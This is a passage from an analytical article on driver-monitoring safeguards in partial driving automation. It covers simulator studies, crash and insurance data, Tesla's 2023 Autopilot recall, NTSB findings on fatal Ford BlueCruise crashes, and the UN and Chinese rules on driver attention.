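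Cabrall and colleagues also report that cars spent less time off the road with the backup than with manual driving (4 percent compared with 7 percent). They call the difference significant, but their p-value of 0.068 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment supports the claim that people watch the road more when they are driving than when they are supervising, but it does not show that this backup would make them safer than driving alone.

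For half of the students with a backup, the car gave no sign that the backup existed, because drivers who know about one may rely on it. Hiding it made no measurable difference in these short drives. In a production car, owners would soon learn about it from the manual or the first time it took over.

Among the students who supervised, 10 of the 13 with their hands free did nothing about the fallen tree, compared with 2 of the 13 with a hand on the wheel, although both groups looked away about equally often. This conflicts with the track experiments, in which holding the wheel did not make drivers steer sooner. The hands-free students may have been unsure whether they were allowed to touch the wheel, and after encountering the tree, the two groups responded equally often to the motorcycle.

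### What buyers would give up

One objection to all these arrangements is that people buy partial automation to do less. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 13 to 18 percent of each group of owners preferred to be involved in steering, while 66 to 76 percent preferred to let the system handle things on its own. A carmaker that required its customers to steer could lose them to competitors that didn't require it.

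IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports a more hopeful finding, that drivers seem to prefer features that require them to stay engaged. Automotive Fleet reports from the same survey that about 66 percent of drivers who preferred hands-on lane centering would buy a car with it, while fewer than half would buy a hands-free version. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because these people had already said which version they preferred. People may also like the idea of staying engaged before they own such a system, then enjoy it less on a daily commute.

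How much comfort a driver loses depends on what the design demands. Cooperative steering takes away almost none, because the driver can still leave the steering to the car. It may even be more pleasant, since owners who thought their system stayed on while they steered liked its response better than those who thought it switched off. Continuous haptic support keeps the driver's hands busy, but people in the simulator reported a lower workload with it than without.

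Drivers put in the most effort when the automation is only a backup. Students with a backup rated the effort of making progress at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for those who supervised automation, though the two groups were about equally satisfied with the automation. They gave these ratings after less than three minutes of driving, too soon for many people to mind steering for themselves.

The objection also combines two kinds of comfort. Lane centering can spare a driver's arms on a long journey without making him less watchful. The other comfort is not having to watch the road, which partial automation does not offer, even if many owners use it as though it did. A design that takes away only this second comfort removes something the carmaker should not have sold. But the two are hard to separate on a straight motorway. Mueller and colleagues point out that such roads give drivers little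 to do beyond minor adjustments for long periods. Nobody yet knows how to keep drivers sharing the steering there without giving them unnecessary work.

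## Crashes, recalls and rules

The experiments and surveys so far measured where drivers looked, what they did with their hands and how quickly they reacted. Safeguards that improve these behaviors should prevent some crashes, but this is difficult to show because crashes are rare, drivers use the automation for only part of their mileage, and the same cars have other features that also prevent crashes.

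### Why an effect is hard to detect

Suppose a stricter gaze camera prevents a quarter of the crashes that happen with the automation on, and drivers use the automation for 20 percent of their motorway miles. If their crash rate per mile would otherwise be the same with the automation on or off, the camera reduces their motorway crashes by only 5 percent. A study would need roughly 6,000 crashes in cars with the stricter camera, and as many in cars without it, to have a good chance of detecting so small a difference. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS analysis covering 17 American states, had only 69 motorway crashes in one of the groups it compared.

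Drivers also vary widely in how much they use the automation. Cicchino cites a field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist in which drivers had it on for anywhere from 0.2 to 65 percent of their motorway miles. In a study of General Motors cars, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28 percent of the cars that had it. IIHS points out that insurance claims don't show whether the automation was on or what type of road the car was on. Comparing cars with and without the feature therefore mostly compares people driving by hand.

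Comparing crash rates with the automation on and off creates a different problem, because drivers use it mostly on the safest roads. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove but had only 10 percent of the crashes, according to figures in Cicchino's paper. The crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate elsewhere. A system that had no effect would appear to prevent about two thirds of crashes if someone compared its crash rate on interstates with the rate for all drivers on other roads. When Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for motorway driving, the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank.

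Regulators also don't hear about every crash. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the event, but a manufacturer can report only what it knows about. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. According to its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash after two weeks, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of another after a month, when NTSB investigators called.

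Ford's cars send data to the company wirelessly, but the data do not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. Ford learned of at least 16 of the 35 crashes it reported between July 2021 and December 2025 from the driver or the driver's representative. The board found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and how they learn of them. A company with better data could therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

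### Crash rates with and without partial automation

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the data covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years, and IIHS (2020) warned that the sample was too small for much confidence.

Larger studies in 2021 did not confirm the benefit. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking had 13 percent fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Partial automation did not reduce BMW claims any further.

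Even the apparent benefit of BMW's adaptive cruise control is doubtful. Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds on some models. The braking system could account for the whole difference.

She then looked for a benefit where partial automation should be most likely to provide one. She counted only police-reported motorway crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally. Her models adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

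| Cars and crash type | Compared with | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | Emergency braking alone | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | Lane departure prevention alone | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | Lane departure prevention alone | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

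Something other than automation must explain at least part of the better crash record of Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. They had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but they did even better on slow local roads, where people seldom use the system and where it cannot steer at low speeds unless it is following another vehicle. Better headlights may be one reason, since the advantage in lane departures was larger in the dark than in daylight. Drivers who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful.

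The comparison could also hide a real benefit of the automation, because Cicchino knew roughly how far the cars had travelled in total but not how far on each type of road. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, her method would make them look safer than they were on local roads and less safe than they were on motorways. For BMW, the confidence interval includes both a 30 percent reduction in lane departures and a 15 percent increase.

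Both carmakers' systems were early designs that required hands on the wheel, so the study cannot show whether a gaze camera does better than a wheel sensor. The closest evidence on cameras is a study by Leslie and others, cited by Cicchino, which compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on motorways. It found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane-departure crashes. The camera could still be useful, because it might offset an added risk from hands-free driving. To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to compare cars with the same automation but different monitoring.

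### The 2023 Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled Autopilot and used a software update to strengthen the safeguards in about two million cars. Because the cars themselves stayed the same, the recall came close to allowing a comparison of weaker and stronger safeguards.

The recall followed years of crashes. AgriNews (2023) traces them to a 2016 collision in Florida, in which a Tesla drove under a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation of that crash without seeking a recall. Teslas later hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and in 2021 the agency opened a new investigation, which eventually focused on 322 crashes.

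NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. At least 13 of the crashes the agency examined were fatal and involved apparent misuse of the system. The investigation could not show how many similar crashes happen during manual driving.

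In its recall filing, Tesla said the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Teslarati identifies the update as software version 2023.44.30, which added controls and alerts to remind drivers of their responsibility. The car made extra checks when drivers switched on the automated steering, used it away from motorways, or approached traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising the car would lose access to it. This penalty depends on a driver's record, not just their response to the latest alert, as Mueller and colleagues later recommended.

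In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query to assess whether the update had worked. It was concerned about crashes in updated cars and the results of its preliminary tests. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that at least 20 crashes had involved cars with the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Some crashes would be expected even if the update had halved the crash rate. The number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many miles people drove with Autopilot on, or how many crashes would have happened with the old software in the same months.

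When NHTSA covered the camera facing the driver, it found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. Drivers who block the camera, or whose cars lack one, might therefore get their first warning no sooner than with the old software. The test does not show how the new software behaves when the camera can see the driver's face, and it does not cover the later suspension.

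Almost 99 percent of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the remedy by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how widely Tesla distributed the software, not whether drivers paid more attention. As of October 2026, NHTSA appears not to have announced an outcome of the recall query.

The recall would have been much more informative about the update's effects if Tesla had updated a randomly chosen half of the cars a few months before the rest. The two halves would have differed only in their software, so researchers could have compared crashes per mile with Autopilot on and how often drivers looked away. Delaying a safety remedy for a million cars would have been hard to justify, but even a delay of a few weeks would have allowed a comparison of alerts and glances. Instead, the update reached cars over a short period,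 and anyone comparing crashes before and after it must allow for seasons, traffic, other software changes and publicity about the recall.

### What the monitors recorded before fatal crashes

Investigating a single crash can show how a safeguard failed, but not how many crashes it prevents. Across three fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, a wheel sensor and a gaze camera each registered a driver as attentive, or nearly so, shortly before impact.

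In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane towards the point where two roads divided and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing its driver. The torque sensor had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the last 6. The car's last alert to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier. He did not brake or steer away. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed to his inattention.

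Six seconds with hands off the wheel was too short to trigger an alert, because the car allowed hands-free periods many times as long. A camera that tracked the driver's gaze should have been better at detecting a driver looking down at a phone.

Both Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the 2024 crashes had a gaze camera. BlueCruise warned drivers after they looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If a driver kept looking away, the car escalated from a message and chime to continuous sound and vibration, and then braked to a crawl or a stop. The timer restarted whenever the camera detected a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds.

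On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford driver following directions to a charging station at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in his lane, killing its driver. Data recovered by the NTSB showed that in the last five seconds he alternated between looking at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and glancing at the road. His three glances at the road together lasted at most 0.4 seconds. Each one restarted the driver-monitoring system's timer for looking away from the road. The system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in those five seconds.

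The board concluded that Ford's system had not dealt effectively with drivers' repeated glances away, and recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period. The EU's distraction-warning rule can also miss this pattern.

It is less certain that such a timer would have saved the Honda driver. The Ford had already given its driver audible warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, he was about 270 metres from the Honda, on a straight road where he could have seen it for almost 12 seconds in total. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, he would have needed about 145 metres to stop. The warnings did not escalate further, so he must have looked up, but he did not respond to the car ahead. He later told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

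The driver had to watch for stopped vehicles himself, because Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for them when traveling above 65 mph, where false detections could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but never triggered any braking. The driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in the car and may have seen it slow for traffic many times, as the drivers in Victor's track experiments had before the obstacle appeared.

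The board named his distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause. It listed the system's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the lane.

The Philadelphia crash, on 3 March 2024, exposed a different weakness. At 3:16 a.m., a Ford travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit one of two cars stopped in its lane. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The monitor recorded the Ford driver's eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it.

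The board concluded that she was probably using her phone. The camera estimated the direction of her gaze but not how far away she was looking, so it could not distinguish the road from a phone held in the same direction. She received one warning to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash, and the monitor recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds later. She may have raised the phone after the warning or held it there by chance, but in either case the monitor could record her as watching the road when she was not.

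The board attributed the crash to the driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance on the automation, and blamed Ford for letting the system run so far above the speed limit. At 72 mph, the car covered about 32 metres every second, compared with 20 metres at 45 mph. A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash still found a high alcohol level, and another test found cannabis. Ford's monitor was not designed to detect impairment, and a drunk driver may look at the road when told to and still fail to act.

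The board recommended that Ford close the gaps these crashes revealed with monitoring that can distinguish a glance at the road from a look at a phone, and with earlier alerts that use more than one sense. It also asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in cars with partial automation and to require cars to record how the automation was working. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car did not record the crash, possibly because it lost power.

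### What the rules require

The United States has no federal performance standard for monitoring drivers who use partial automation. IIHS tries to make up for this with ratings for buyers, but carmakers don't have to meet its criteria. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets conditions for approving partial automation in countries that apply the regulation.

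China has gone further by making its own standard for combined driver assistance systems compulsory. Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* that the industry ministry announced the standard on 2 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* gives its number as GB 47955—2026 and puts the share of new Chinese passenger cars with such systems at 70 percent. The public debate that preceded the standard intensified after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in March 2025, killing its driver and two passengers.

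The Chinese timings in the table come from the September 2025 drafting notes, and the final thresholds may differ. The lockout comes from China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, which describes the same draft.

| | IIHS ratings | UN Regulation 171 | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | The car should check that they are on the wheel or ready to take it | The car must detect when the driver is not ready to steer | First request within 5 seconds of letting go, or 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road |
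| Gaze | The car should check the direction of the face or eyes | The car must detect when the driver looks away | First request within 5 seconds of looking away |
| Escalation | Several kinds of alert, then a slowdown | Requests to hold the wheel or look up, then an alert to take control, then a stop | Stronger requests, then a controlled stop |
| Lockout | For the rest of the drive | After prolonged or repeated disengagement | At least 30 minutes |

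The rules resemble one another partly because the Chinese drafters started from the UN regulation. They spent early 2024 going through it clause by clause to find requirements they could measure, then combined it with existing Chinese standards. They took the final stopping procedure from another UN regulation, on steering equipment, which set Europe's old hands-on rule.

The draft's deadlines apply above 10 km/h. If a driver looks away and ignores every alert, the car must strengthen the request within 3 seconds, tell the driver to take control within another 5, and begin a controlled stop within a further 10. The sequence can last 23 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 700 metres. For a driver who watches the road but keeps their hands off the wheel, it can last 30 seconds, or about 920 metres. The old European rule allowed a minute before the automation ended.

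The draft also addresses the danger of stopping in a live lane. If a car can change lanes on its own initiative or after asking the driver, the draft requires it to be able to change lanes during a controlled stop on motorways and similar roads. The manufacturer may choose a hard shoulder, the lane to the right or the car's own lane as the place to stop, so the car may still stop in traffic.

A 5-second limit on looking away would not by itself have changed the San Antonio crash, since Ford's limit was also 5 seconds. The draft's lockout might have, because it applies after repeated lapses of hands or gaze as well as after a controlled stop. The Ford driver received two warnings within 21 seconds, and a car that counted warnings could have detected the pattern, whereas the Ford's timer reset after each lapse. Whether the lockout would have come in time depends on how many lapses the rule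 allows.

The draft also makes it easier for drivers to step in. If a driver brakes and slows the car by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds, the system may resume controlling the speed without another command. The drafters matched this provision to the UN regulation. As in the argument for cooperative steering, they reasoned that drivers may hesitate to brake as the gap ahead shrinks if they know that touching the brake will switch the system off.

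### Which requirements rest on crash evidence

The requirement with the best evidence is automatic emergency braking, which doesn't depend on the driver's attention. China's draft requires it in cars with partial automation, and IIHS wants it to stay on whenever the automation is in use. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without them (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 64 percent). Other American studies found similar reductions across all roads. But emergency braking was on in both Fords and did nothing, so a system that prevents about half of rear-end crashes on average may still fail when the car ahead is stationary at night.

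China's draft also requires lane-keeping assistance, for which the evidence is weaker. On motorways, it was associated with 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes in the Rogues and 9 percent fewer in the BMWs, but either difference could be due to chance.

Research linking glances of more than two seconds to crashes indirectly supports limits on how long drivers can look away. It does not show that a camera with a 5-second limit prevents crashes, and if anything it favours a stricter limit. The evidence for escalating alerts concerns driver behaviour rather than crashes, and the month-long Tesla study had mixed results, since escalated alerts became rarer but initial ones became more common.

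The case for lockouts rests mainly on reasoning. The Chinese drafters say theirs should keep drivers from habitually disengaging and misusing the system over the long term. They may well be right, but nobody has compared crash rates between drivers who face a lockout and similar drivers who don't. Nor has anyone shown that a 30-minute lockout deters misuse better than one that lasts ten minutes or the rest of the trip.

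The draft's approval tests will not settle these questions, because they assess the car rather than its everyday drivers. Testers drive the car for 72 hours on each class of road where the automation works and stage a series of hazards on a track, running each test once. A professional tester who looks away on purpose can confirm that the warning arrives on time but cannot show how commuters will respond to it after a year.

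China's standard could produce better evidence once it takes effect. It requires cars to record data so that investigators can reconstruct crashes, and it will change the safeguards in a large share of the country's new cars. As with the 20 crashes after Tesla's recall, crash records alone would not be enough. Researchers would also need to know how far people drove with the automation on without crashing, on which roads, and how often the car had to prompt them to pay attention.
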